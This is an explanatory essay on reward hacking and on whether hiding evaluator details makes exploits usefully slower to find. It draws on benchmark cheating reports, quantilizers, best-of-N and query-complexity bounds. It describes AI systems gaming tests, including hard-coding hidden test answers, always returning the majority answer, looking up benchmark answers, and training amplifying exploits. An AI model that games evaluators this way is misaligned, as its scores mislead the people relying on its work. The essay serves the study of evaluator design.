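# Whether making metric exploits slower to find counts as safety when search is limited

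## The claim, the reply and what "safety" could mean here

People who build AI systems can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they measure something close to it, called the metric, and train or instruct the system to raise it. The evaluator is whatever computes the metric, such as a test suite, a scoring program or sometimes a second AI model acting as judge. Because the metric is only a proxy, a system may be able to score well without doing the job. Each way of doing this is an exploit, and a system that uses one, in training or at run time, is reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes many attempts and an algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, or reward.

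One obvious precaution is knowledge restriction, which means withholding information that would help the system find exploits, such as how the evaluator works. The obvious objection is that the exploit is still there and the system will simply take longer to find it. But real systems have limited time, computing power and attempts, so a system may reach one of these limits long before it would find the exploit. The dispute is over whether that delay counts as safety.

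### A program-writing service and its tests

Suppose a customer asks a code-writing service for a function that checks whether an eight-character booking reference is valid. The evaluator runs the function on forty hidden tests, each a reference paired with the right answer. The metric is the share of tests the function passes.

The service could work out the rule for valid references and write correct code. It could instead special-case the tests by writing a function that looks each reference up in a table of the forty test references and returns the stored answer. That function would be useless on any other reference. If 36 of the forty references are valid, a simpler exploit, always answering "valid", scores 90%.

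An episode is one complete attempt, from reading the request to handing in the function. The service resets after each episode. A query is a submission for which the evaluator returns a score. The budget is the limit on the whole search, measured in time, compute, queries, episodes or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Hiding the tests takes away the contents of the table, but it hardly affects the other exploit, the function that always answers "valid". A service allowed two queries can find that function by trying each constant answer once.

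*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) runs a full-scale version of this arrangement. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, with 4 to 18 hours for each, and fourteen models each attempted every task eight times. An agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) can test its work on the cases it receives. A separate verifier then scores the final submission on hidden cases that the agent cannot inspect or query. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, used 211 million tokens and cost about $105 per attempt. Models scored 18 points lower on average on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. Much of that gap is probably over-fitting without any cheating, but it gives an idea of how far a visible score can overstate the quality of the work.

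Besides relying on secrecy, the builders tested each task before accepting it by telling agents to get a high score without doing the engineering. In some of these trials, they also gave the agents the verifier's source code. Some models still cheated deliberately in the real runs. Setting those runs to zero lowered eight of the 2,912 scores, because the other cheating runs had already scored zero.

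A search can find an exploit without bad intent or anything resembling a plan to cheat. In a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a picture of advanced AI in which much of the safety comes from bounds on what systems do. He described a growing collection of services, each built to perform some task, whereas much of the earlier writing had imagined a single powerful agent with open-ended goals. Drexler (2018), in a talk of the same name, said that services do something someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His favourite example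 is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation and is then finished. Such a system may know an enormous amount about the world, since limiting its task does not require limiting its knowledge.

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) lists some tools for designers who do want to bound a system's knowledge. Knowledge metering controls what information goes into the system. Distillation rebuilds the system in the most compact form that can still learn, which removes surplus knowledge. Checkpoint and restart begins every task from the same saved state, so nothing carries over from the previous one. The 2019 report gives the principle behind these tools, that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs. Inference can take a system somewhat beyond its inputs, but nobody could infer a Wikipedia article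 from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

This is convincing for facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as the forty test references. It is not convincing for "always answer valid", since any service able to write the function at all can write that one. The principle also has a gap once the service can query the evaluator, because a score is an input. If the service changes its function's answer for one reference and the score moves, the change reveals that the reference is among the forty and what the right answer is.

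In 2015 Drexler wrote that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from samples of everyday world knowledge. He also acknowledged that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could assemble restricted parts into an unrestricted whole.

Drexler also argues in his 2019 report that if designers penalise a system for the resources it uses, optimisation will remove modelling and planning that the task does not need. A perverse plan may then take too much computation to work out, or need resources that the designers did not provide. He infers that a service will not perform hidden tasks that are both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its external objectives. That seems right for elaborate schemes, but small exploits are often neither resource-intensive nor irrelevant. The always-"valid" function is one line long and raises exactly the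 number the service is meant to raise, so pressure to save resources favours it.

### The claim

The case against counting delay as safety runs as follows.

1. Whether an exploit exists depends on the metric, the task and the range of possible submissions. What the system knows does not come into it.
2. A search can land on an exploit without any model of the evaluator. It has only to try things and keep what scores well.
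3. So withholding knowledge leaves the exploit in place and changes only the search cost, meaning the expected number of attempts, or amount of compute, needed to find it.
4. A system with an exploit still in place is not safe.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), provide a formal counterpart to the first step. They compare policies, which are rules for how a system behaves. Write J for the value of a policy under the true goal and J̃ for its value under the proxy, the stand-in that the system optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

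J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π),

so that moving from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the result. The definition assumes nothing about the path a search takes through the policies, so ignorance on the system's part cannot alter the verdict.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If it is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more reward than a truly better choice. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once the policies include every way of randomising between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does (unless the true goal is itself indifferent between them). For finite sets of policies, a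 useful unhackable proxy does exist, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected, but this doesn't guarantee that the proxy a designer has picked is unhackable.

Hackability is also broader than having an exploit. A metric is hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if both policies do most of the job. The theorem therefore supports the first step, but it doesn't show that every realistic metric can be gamed in a way anyone would mind.

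An older case supports the second step. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate produced one that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. The search worked by blind variation and selection and had no information about an evaluator. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) puts language-model agents in a workspace with files and tools and a prompt that does not mention evaluation. Reward hacking there begins when an agent comes across something exploitable, such as a parser or a benchmark script, in the ordinary course of the task. This is weaker support than the circuit because the agents could read the files around them. It shows that a system can find a weakness without being told about the evaluator, but not that it would find one with no view of the evaluator at all.

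The third step needs the most care, because "only" covers an enormous range. If the booking references use 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 2.8 trillion of them, and a service that tested randomly chosen references one at a time would need about 70 billion queries, on average, to hit the first of the forty. The always-"valid" exploit takes two queries. But a service that changed its answers for whole blocks of references at once, and tracked the score, could find a test reference in a few dozen queries. How much withholding knowledge slows the search therefore depends on what the exploit is made of, what the scores reveal and how cleverly the system searches.

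Restricting access can have a real effect. NIST recounts how Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, caught some models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

### The reply

One can reply by accepting the first three steps and rejecting the fourth, because every real search is limited. If finding an exploit takes far more search than the budget allows, the search will nearly always end before it finds one.

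Suppose the hit rate, the probability that an attempt finds an exploit, is one in a million. At $105 an attempt, finding an exploit would cost $105 million on average. A customer who pays for eight attempts spends $840 and runs a risk of about eight in a million. Calling that system unsafe because an exploit exists seems rather like calling a safe insecure because some combination opens it.

Drexler comes close to this argument when he says that competitive systems must deliver results within bounded times and resources, and that perverse planning may need resources designers have left out. But he is describing what optimisation will remove from a system, and he does not discuss a trial-and-error search running out of attempts. Skalse and colleagues come closer. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they ask for future measures that weight it by the probability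 of encountering the bad policies. Although their theorem supports the claim, they also conclude that in practice designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by limiting optimisation, which supports the reply.

The problem with the reply is deciding whose search budget to count. If 100,000 customers each pay for eight attempts, then at the same hit rate it is more likely than not that at least one of the 800,000 attempts finds the exploit (the next section gives the formula). Starting each episode afresh stops a service from building on its earlier failures, but an episode can still find the exploit by luck. Training is a bigger problem. Drexler himself separates developing a service from running it, and notes that developers can use far more information, computation and time than any single task does, and can pool experience from many deployed copies.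 An exploit that is too hard to find during one task may be easy to find during training, and a system that learned it there can use it from the start of the task.

### Three standards of safety

Both arguments can be sound at once, because they attach different meanings to "safe".

The claim relies on the strictest meaning of "safety", which is that no exploit exists. This standard ignores the time, compute and attempts needed to find an exploit, so a delay of any length does not count as safety. Unhackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, would satisfy this standard and is stricter still. A system that meets the standard stays safe when the search budget grows, but hardly any useful metric is likely to meet it.

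The reply relies on a probabilistic standard of safety, under which the chance of finding an exploit within the search budget must be below a stated figure. Search effort, which the word "only" in the claim plays down, is nearly all that matters under this standard. The standard can't be applied until someone specifies the figure, the budget and which attempts share that budget. A metric with a given exploit can meet the standard when the budget is one customer's afternoon and fail it when the budget is a developer's entire training run.

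A stronger way to bring in the budget doesn't depend on luck. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines G(b) as the largest amount by which the metric could overstate the true result, over all the policies in a given class that a budget b allows. The paper says that this measures what is available, which may be more than any particular search would find. If D(b) is the furthest those policies can get from the starting system, and the metric's error at distance d is never more than ε(d), then G(b) ≤ ε(D(b)). A designer who could show that ε(D(b)) is small would know that no large exploit was within reach. Establishing ε for a real evaluator is an empirical problem that the proof leaves open.

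The third standard is economic: finding an exploit costs more than it is worth. Each claim in the reply that nobody would pay shifts the argument to this standard. It differs from the second standard because a search can be a poor investment yet succeed on its first attempt, or fit well within the budget yet not be worth doing. The economic standard suits a searcher who weighs costs and can decide not to search, such as a thief considering whether to attack a vault. It suits the program-writing service much less well, because the customer is already paying for the attempts in order to get a program written, and an exploit found along the way costs nothing extra. Once training has strengthened the exploit, the system can use it again on every later task, so its value depends on how often the evaluator will keep rewarding it.

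## The chance of finding an exploit by repeated sampling

In the simplest case, one formula gives the chance that a search finds an exploit within its budget. Suppose that N attempts are independent and that each has the same hit rate p. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p and all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance of at least one hit never exceeds Np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. When Np is well below 1, the two are nearly equal. More generally, when p is small, the chance of at least one hit is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the product Np. For the 800,000 attempts in the previous section, at a hit rate of one in a million, Np is 0.8 and the chance of at least one hit is about 55%.

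The bound Np holds even if the attempts are not independent. Attempts that tend to succeed or fail together have a lower chance of producing at least one hit than independent attempts do. A search that never repeats an attempt has a higher chance and can reach the bound. If one string in ten million works, trying all ten million is certain to find it, while ten million random draws find it about 63% of the time.

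### Cutting the hit rate and capping the attempts

Restricting knowledge lowers p, the chance that one attempt finds the exploit, and a budget caps N, the number of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would find an exploit, and hiding how the evaluator works makes that a thousand times rarer.

| Hit rate per attempt | Attempts | Np | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 63% |
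| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 | about 63% |

At 10,000 attempts the restriction looks very effective, but making a thousand times as many attempts cancels the benefit. If a customer will accept a 1% chance that the search finds an exploit, the restriction raises the permitted number of attempts from about 100 to about 100,000.

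Whether ten million attempts is a lot depends on the price of each one. Cole and colleagues reported $105 per attempt for the best model on *OWE-Bench*, so ten million would cost about a billion dollars. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) paid 0.72 cents for each attempt by a cheaper model at fixing a real software bug, so ten million would cost $72,000.

Brown and colleagues faced the same dispute when sampling for correct answers rather than exploits. They point out that with unlimited samples, a model that gives every possible sequence some probability will solve every problem, but that this is useful only if a feasible budget is enough. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) likewise distinguishes a success probability of exactly zero, which no budget can overcome, from a tiny one, which may be a practical barrier even though unlimited repetition would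 eventually succeed.

### Unequal hit rates and several exploits

Using a single p is a simplification, because hit rates vary from task to task. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an example in which attempts always succeed on the same half of the tasks and never succeed on the rest. Two attempts per task then solve half of the tasks, but the formula predicts three quarters if p is set to the average hit rate of 1/2.

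The error can be large in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that one small language model solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's own success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the error is always an overestimate, so applying the formula to an average rate gives an upper bound.

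The average hit rate can hide which tasks are dangerous, even though it overstates the share of tasks on which a search will find an exploit. Suppose 1,000 tasks have an average hit rate of one in 10 million. One task could have a hit rate of one in 10,000 while the other 999 have no exploit at all. Running 10,000 attempts on that one task would then give the odds in the first row of the table.

When a task has several exploits, the chance that an attempt finds at least one is at most the sum of the chances of finding each, and equals that sum when no attempt can find two at once. A thousand exploits, each with a one in 10 million chance of being found per attempt, are together about as easy to find as a single exploit with a one in 10,000 chance.

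Knowledge restriction has a limited effect because hiding a fact makes only some exploits rarer. Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, and 1% of that chance comes from an exploit like always answering "valid", which doesn't depend on the hidden fact. Making all the other exploits a thousand times rarer cuts the total chance by a factor of only about 90. The chance of finding an exploit in 10,000 attempts is then 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if every exploit had become a thousand times rarer. Hiding the fact better would lower the 1.1% very little.

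### Picking the best of N samples

Many systems use best-of-N sampling, which means they draw N candidates, score them all and submit the one with the highest score. Compared with a single draw, this raises the probability of submitting any particular outcome at most N-fold. The system can submit an outcome only if it draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one.

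Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. For an outcome y, let F be the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outcomes tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

F^N − (F⁻)^N.

The difference F − F⁻ is the starting probability of y, and the N-fold cap follows because neither F nor F⁻ exceeds 1. If y is an exploit with the highest score of all, then F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p. The system selects such an exploit whenever it draws it, so the chance of selecting it is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

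Researchers more often describe best-of-N by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting distribution, which measures how far selection shifts the probabilities on average. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8.2 for N = 10,000. The same N can still make a rare exploit almost 10,000 times more likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of related measures that can give more weight to the outcomes whose probability rises most. For the most extreme measure in the family, the bound is log N, which means that best-of-N can make no outcome more than N times as likely.

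The benefit of extra samples can grow much more slowly than the risk of finding an exploit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, in a model where true quality follows a normal distribution, even a perfect selector choosing among N samples gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations over the average sample. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises that limit from about 3.0 to 4.3, while the upper bound on the probability of finding an exploit rises a hundredfold.

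### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the multiplier in advance. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. Rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to 1 multiplies each by at most 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this bound as a lemma.

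A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore has the same cap as best-of-100, but its cap stays the same when more computing power lets the system draw more candidates. If the system draws a million candidates and submits one at random from the best-scoring 1%, any exploit is still at most 100 times more likely to be submitted than if the system drew only one candidate. Under best-of-N with the same million candidates, the cap is a million. The quantilizer also gives an exploit no extra chance of being chosen for outscoring the other candidates in the top fraction.

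Capping the probabilities also caps the expected harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which explains that using a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times the expected harm of using the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that keeps to the same limit on expected harm does better.

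The guarantee covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent takes seven steps and picks each from the top tenth of its options. The probability of a particular seven-step sequence can then rise by a factor of 10 million, enough to turn a one-in-10-million exploit into a certainty. Quantilizing over whole sequences keeps the factor at 10, but the system then has to generate and rank complete plans.

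### What the starting distribution must be like

Both caps multiply a starting probability, so they are useful only if that probability is small. Best-of-N usually starts from the model as its developer trained it. If training has already made a top-scoring exploit appear in one sample in ten, best-of-10 submits an exploit 65% of the time, and the tenfold cap gives no protection.

Carey gives the conditions that a quantilizer's trusted distribution must satisfy. He splits an action's value into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. The guarantee requires the average implicit reward of the human demonstrations to be at least some value −k, and it requires an upper limit on the implicit reward. If that limit is zero, the written reward can overstate an action's value but never understate it, and the expected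 loss from what the designer left out is at most k/q.

The upper limit matters because an average can look fine when excellent actions offset terrible ones. A quantilizer might keep the terrible actions and discard the excellent ones. Carey shows that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, quantilizers have no performance guarantee, though imitating the demonstrations still has one.

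He also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor metrics. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory's guarantee applied. The experiments are small, and I wouldn't rely on them much except as evidence that straightforward maximising failed.

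*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more basic objection, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its starting distribution exactly to the extent that it is more powerful. This is right about the cap, because the factor 1/q limits how much likelier a rare, brilliant correct solution can become, just as it does for an exploit. Quantilizing helps most when good solutions are fairly common in the trusted distribution and exploits are very rare.

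### Finding an exploit and submitting it

A search may generate an exploit but submit something else. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the system selects it, and the second chance can be the lower one. When Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to each mathematics problem, at least one was correct for 98% of the problems, but the usual selection methods picked a correct answer only about 41% of the time.

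Exploits have an advantage in selection because the evaluator, by definition, scores them highly. How much this matters depends on the selection rule. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the tests honestly and a one in 10 million chance of passing by an exploit. If the system submits a random passing candidate, the chance that it submits an exploit stays below about one in 10,000 however many attempts it makes. If it submits the top scorer and the exploit outscores every honest solution, the chance reaches 63% after 10 million attempts.

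Pass-or-fail selection offers much less protection on hard tasks. If honest solutions are as rare as exploits, at one in 10 million, half of all passing candidates are exploits. If the task is impossible, all of them are. Selection also can't prevent damage done during the attempt, such as an agent deleting files while looking for a high score.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the top-score problem in models that control robots. As N grew, the selected candidate was more often one whose predicted score was too high. With N at 75, the researchers tried selecting at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

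### When one hit is too many

A 0.1% chance of finding an exploit may be acceptable for a booking form but not for a system that controls something dangerous. If an exploit would cause $1 billion of damage and each attempt has a one in 10 million chance of finding it, each attempt carries an expected loss of $100. Capping the number of attempts limits the total expected loss but doesn't change the expected loss per attempt, so no attempts should be made if each is worth less than $100.

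Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found real cases of this kind. They let models retry programming tasks until a program passed the standard tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. A correct program earned one point, and a false pass lost between zero and eight. Even if computing power were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high. Most of the false passes presumably came from ordinary bugs rather than exploits, but the same trade-off applies to both.

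### When attempts learn from earlier scores

The hit rate, which everything above treats as fixed, changes during training because the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study a simplified case with one good output and K bad ones. The starting model produces a bad output with total probability ε, and a faulty judge scores each bad output higher than the good one by a margin γ. In their idealised version of training, with optimisation pressure β, the odds of a bad output rise by a factor of e^(βγ). If ε is one in 10 million, half of all outputs are bad once βγ reaches about 16.

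Real training can reward an exploit only after the model samples it, so the time until the first exploit can still follow the sampling formula. But if partial versions of the exploit earn some reward, the chance of sampling the full exploit may rise before it first appears.

Rarity also makes exploits harder for developers to find. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who has experts label sampled outputs and corrects the judge only on those outputs. If there are a thousand bad outputs and ε is one in 10,000, their theorem implies that even 18 million labels on the starting model's samples would probably leave some errors that training could amplify. About 20,000 labels would probably be enough if the developer instead sampled from a distribution weighted towards what an optimised model might produce.

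A search can also improve without training, by using earlier scores to choose its next attempt. Suppose this doubles the hit rate every 1,000 attempts, starting from one in 10 million. The chance of a hit within 10,000 attempts is then about 10%, compared with 0.1% at a fixed hit rate, and it passes 50% after about 12,700 attempts instead of 6.9 million.

A version of the bound still holds when attempts depend on earlier ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that, for a checker that might accept wrong answers, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the limits on the chance of error at each decision, provided each limit holds whatever happened earlier. The same proof covers hits on an exploit, but a designer needs a limit on the hit rate that holds after every sequence of scores the search might receive. A hit rate measured on independent attempts does not provide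 that limit.

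## What query-complexity results prove about black-box search

Query complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many times a search must query an evaluator before it succeeds. It deals with black-box search, where a searcher can learn about the metric only by submitting something and reading the score. When attempts build on each other, designers need a limit on the hit rate, and query-complexity results provide one for some problems.

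Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines the query complexity of a class F of problems as

inf_A sup_{f ∈ F} E[T(A, f)].

Here T(A, f) is the number of evaluations that algorithm A makes on problem f, up to and including the first one at a best-scoring point. For each algorithm, the formula takes the expected number of evaluations on the problem in F where that number is highest, and then takes the lowest of these values across all algorithms. If the best-scoring submission is an exploit, the result is the expected number of evaluations needed to find it. Computation between evaluations is not counted, however long it takes, which matters a great deal for AI systems.

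### A needle in a haystack

Let S be the set of possible submissions, and suppose one of them scores 1 and all the others score 0. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) prove that the query complexity of this problem is exactly (|S| + 1)/2.

Half of the proof shows that submitting the elements of S in random order, without repeats, achieves this expected number of queries. The winner is equally likely to come at any position from 1 to |S|, so its average position is (|S| + 1)/2.

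When only one of the |S| possible submissions wins, no search can guarantee an expected number of submissions below (|S| + 1)/2. If the winner is chosen uniformly at random, a miss rules out only the submission tried, so after m different misses each of the remaining |S| − m submissions is equally likely to win. Every deterministic search that avoids repeats therefore averages (|S| + 1)/2 submissions, whatever order it uses. By Yao's minimax principle, a randomised search's expected number of submissions on its hardest problem is at least the average for the best deterministic search on problems drawn at random, so the same bound applies to randomised searches.

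If an exploit works only when thirty yes-or-no choices are all correct, there are about 1.07 billion combinations, and finding the exploit takes about 537 million queries on average. A search capped at 1,000 queries succeeds with probability just under one in a million, which exactly equals the bound Np from the previous section.

With k winning submissions, the expected number of queries falls to (|S| + 1)/(k + 1). In a random ordering, the k winners divide the |S| − k losers into k + 1 groups (some perhaps empty), and by symmetry each group has the same average size, (|S| − k)/(k + 1). The search goes through the first group and then finds a winner, so adding one query for the winner gives the formula. A thousand winners among the 1.07 billion combinations reduce the expected number to about 1.07 million queries, and a million winners reduce it to about 1,074.

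These figures assume that the winners are equally likely to be anywhere. Cryptographers ensure this by drawing a secret key at random, but nobody does the same for the flaws in a test suite.

### Partial credit

Now let the score be the number of correct choices, a problem theorists call OneMax. A search can start anywhere, flip one choice at a time, and keep each flip that raises the score. For thirty choices it needs at most 31 queries, compared with 537 million for the needle. The two problems have the same possible submissions and the same winner, and differ only in the information the score provides.

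Even 31 is more than necessary. Doerr describes a 1963 result by Erdős and Rényi on coin-weighing puzzles. For n choices, a number of random submissions proportional to n/log n will very probably provide enough information to work out the answer. No submission needs to depend on earlier scores, so forbidding adaptive search would not help if someone could collect the scores and analyse them afterwards.

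A counting argument sets a minimum number of queries. A score from 0 to 30 has 31 possible values, so it carries at most about 5 bits of information. The answer contains 30 bits, so no strategy can average fewer than six queries. A more detailed score can reveal far more. If the choices are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one score shows exactly which of them are right, and the second query can submit the correct answer.

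This last problem gives a simple measure of how much restricting knowledge slows a search when scores are informative. If the designer hides how much each choice is worth, the number of queries needed rises from two to at most seven, by a theorem in Doerr's survey. In a related problem, LeadingOnes, the score is the number of right choices before the first wrong one, in some fixed order. When the order is known, a search needs about n/2 queries for n choices. Hiding the order raises this to something proportional to n log log n, and log log n grows so slowly that it is almost a constant.

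Partial credit can let a system find an exploit in few queries even when the designer hides a lot. The designer can respond by reporting less, for example a single pass or fail instead of the share of tests passed. Doerr gives a theorem that supports this: transforming the scores without changing which submissions are best never makes a problem easier. But honest work uses partial credit too, and a system that receives only "fail" until its program is perfect may never learn to write a perfect program.

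Another response is to limit memory. Droste and colleagues describe a restricted model in which a search carries only a fixed number of past submissions and scores into its next step. Random guessing carries none. If a system gets one query per episode and then forgets everything, it can't use partial credit, and getting all thirty choices right takes about 1.07 billion episodes on average instead of 31 queries. But this protection disappears if one episode allows 31 queries or if training changes the system after each score.

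### Choices that pay off only together

Most exploits probably lie between these extremes, with several things having to be right at once before the score changes. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves a lower bound for problems of this kind, where the search is for a short program that generates a given sequence. A candidate program has fields, such as the operation used at each step, and each field can take d values. Starting from some baseline program, a set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never alters the score but some change to all of them improves it. The coupling width κ is the size of the largest such set.

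In the worst case, a search that sees only scores must try a number of candidates of order

(d − 1)^κ / m,

where m is the number of ways of setting the coupled fields that improve the score. The argument is close to the one for the needle. Every coupled field has to differ from its baseline value, which leaves (d − 1)^κ combinations, and the score is flat until the search hits one of the m good ones. With eight values per field, ten coupled fields and one good combination, that is about 282 million candidates.

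Silva also gives an exact formula for one family of problems, which shows how the cost climbs as partial credit disappears. There are k two-valued fields in blocks of κ, and the score rises only when the search completes the next block. The lowest possible expected cost is 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2. For thirty fields this gives:

| Fields that must be right together | Expected queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
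| 5 | 94 |
| 10 | about 1,536 |
| 15 | 32,768 |
| 30 | about 537 million |

Even an exploit with ten choices coupled at a time is within reach of a modest budget here.

The bound doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it makes three assumptions that may not hold for a real evaluator. The search must see only scores, the score must stay flat until all κ fields change, and the good combinations must lie where they are hardest for that search to find. The coupling width also depends on the baseline, so the problem is much smaller for a model whose first guess already has most of the fields right. A designer can't easily check the width. Silva proves that when the score is given as a logical circuit, even deciding whether the width is at least 1 is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method exists unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently.

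The paper's second main result puts a price on knowledge. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. Let s be the target sequence, N its length, and R a reformulation of the problem that makes it easier to search. Then

K(R) + log₂(search) ≥ [log₂(d − 1)/log₂ d] · K(s) − O(log N),

where "search" is the worst-case number of candidates still to score. Each bit of structure in the reformulation can at most halve the remaining search. For the thirty-choice needle, learning ten of the choices cuts the cost from 537 million queries to about 524,000, a factor of about a thousand, as the law would suggest.

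If this law held generally, a designer could calculate how much delay is lost when a given number of bits leaks, but its conditions are strict. The score must record only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target, and the target must have a single generating program that is as complex as the search space. The reformulation must be of polynomial size and preserve both the score and the way the fields are coupled. The law also covers only searches that keep using the score. In one of Silva's examples, the fields spell out a hidden binary number. A search by score needs about 2^k/2 queries for k fields, while a method that reads the first term of the target sequence recovers the number with a little arithmetic. An agent that opens a file of expected answers avoids the bound in the same way.

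Silva's search engine found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences. All the successful searches finished before the 600-second limit, and only six failed searches ended between the slowest successes and the limit. Silva considers this gap consistent with exponential search time. The evidence is weak, since the engine runs its methods in a fixed order, each with its own deadline, and the paper makes no claim about the gap's width.

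### Scores that point the wrong way

A score can also lead a search away from the best submission. In the Trap problem, each submission is a string of n ones and zeros and scores its number of ones, except that one secret string scores 2n. A search that follows the score climbs towards the string of all ones, wherever the secret string is. Droste and colleagues give the query complexity as (2^n + 1)/2, the same as for a needle, because the other scores are predictable and so carry no information about the secret string.

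In terms of reward hacking, the all-ones string can stand for the honest solution and the secret string for the exploit. The score rises steadily toward the honest solution. The exploit scores higher still, but no rise in score leads the search to it. This is about the best a designer could hope for without removing the exploit. Ordinary hill-climbing is worse than random guessing at finding the exploit because it settles on the honest solution and stays near it.

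Milder deception gives much less protection. In *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) studied a problem on strings of length n in which the score misleads only over one short block at a time. A standard search that keeps a single candidate and never accepts a lower score needs on the order of n³ evaluations. The Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes accepts a lower score, needs only on the order of n². An algorithm that builds a statistical model of good strings needs on the order of n log n, although in their experiments the Metropolis algorithm was fastest at realistic sizes. A designer who measured the delay with the first search would badly overestimate how long the others take.

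### Continuous settings

Some searches adjust numbers rather than make discrete choices. A robot controller might have ten settings, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the score has bounded slope, meaning that if no setting changes by more than δ, the score changes by at most Lδ. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, shows that guaranteeing a result within ε of the best score takes at least

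(L/2ε)^n

queries for n settings. With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and ten settings, that is 100^10, or 10^20. At a billion queries a second it would take about 3,200 years.

The proof uses an evaluator that places the best point only after the search has finished. It divides the space of settings into p^n equal cells, and the evaluator returns 0 for every query. If the search makes fewer than p^n queries, at least one cell contains none. The evaluator can then place a peak of height L/(2p) in the middle of that cell without exceeding the slope limit or contradicting any earlier answer. The search has missed this peak, so its error is at least L/(2p). A search over an evenly spaced grid matches this bound, so no other search does better in the worst case.

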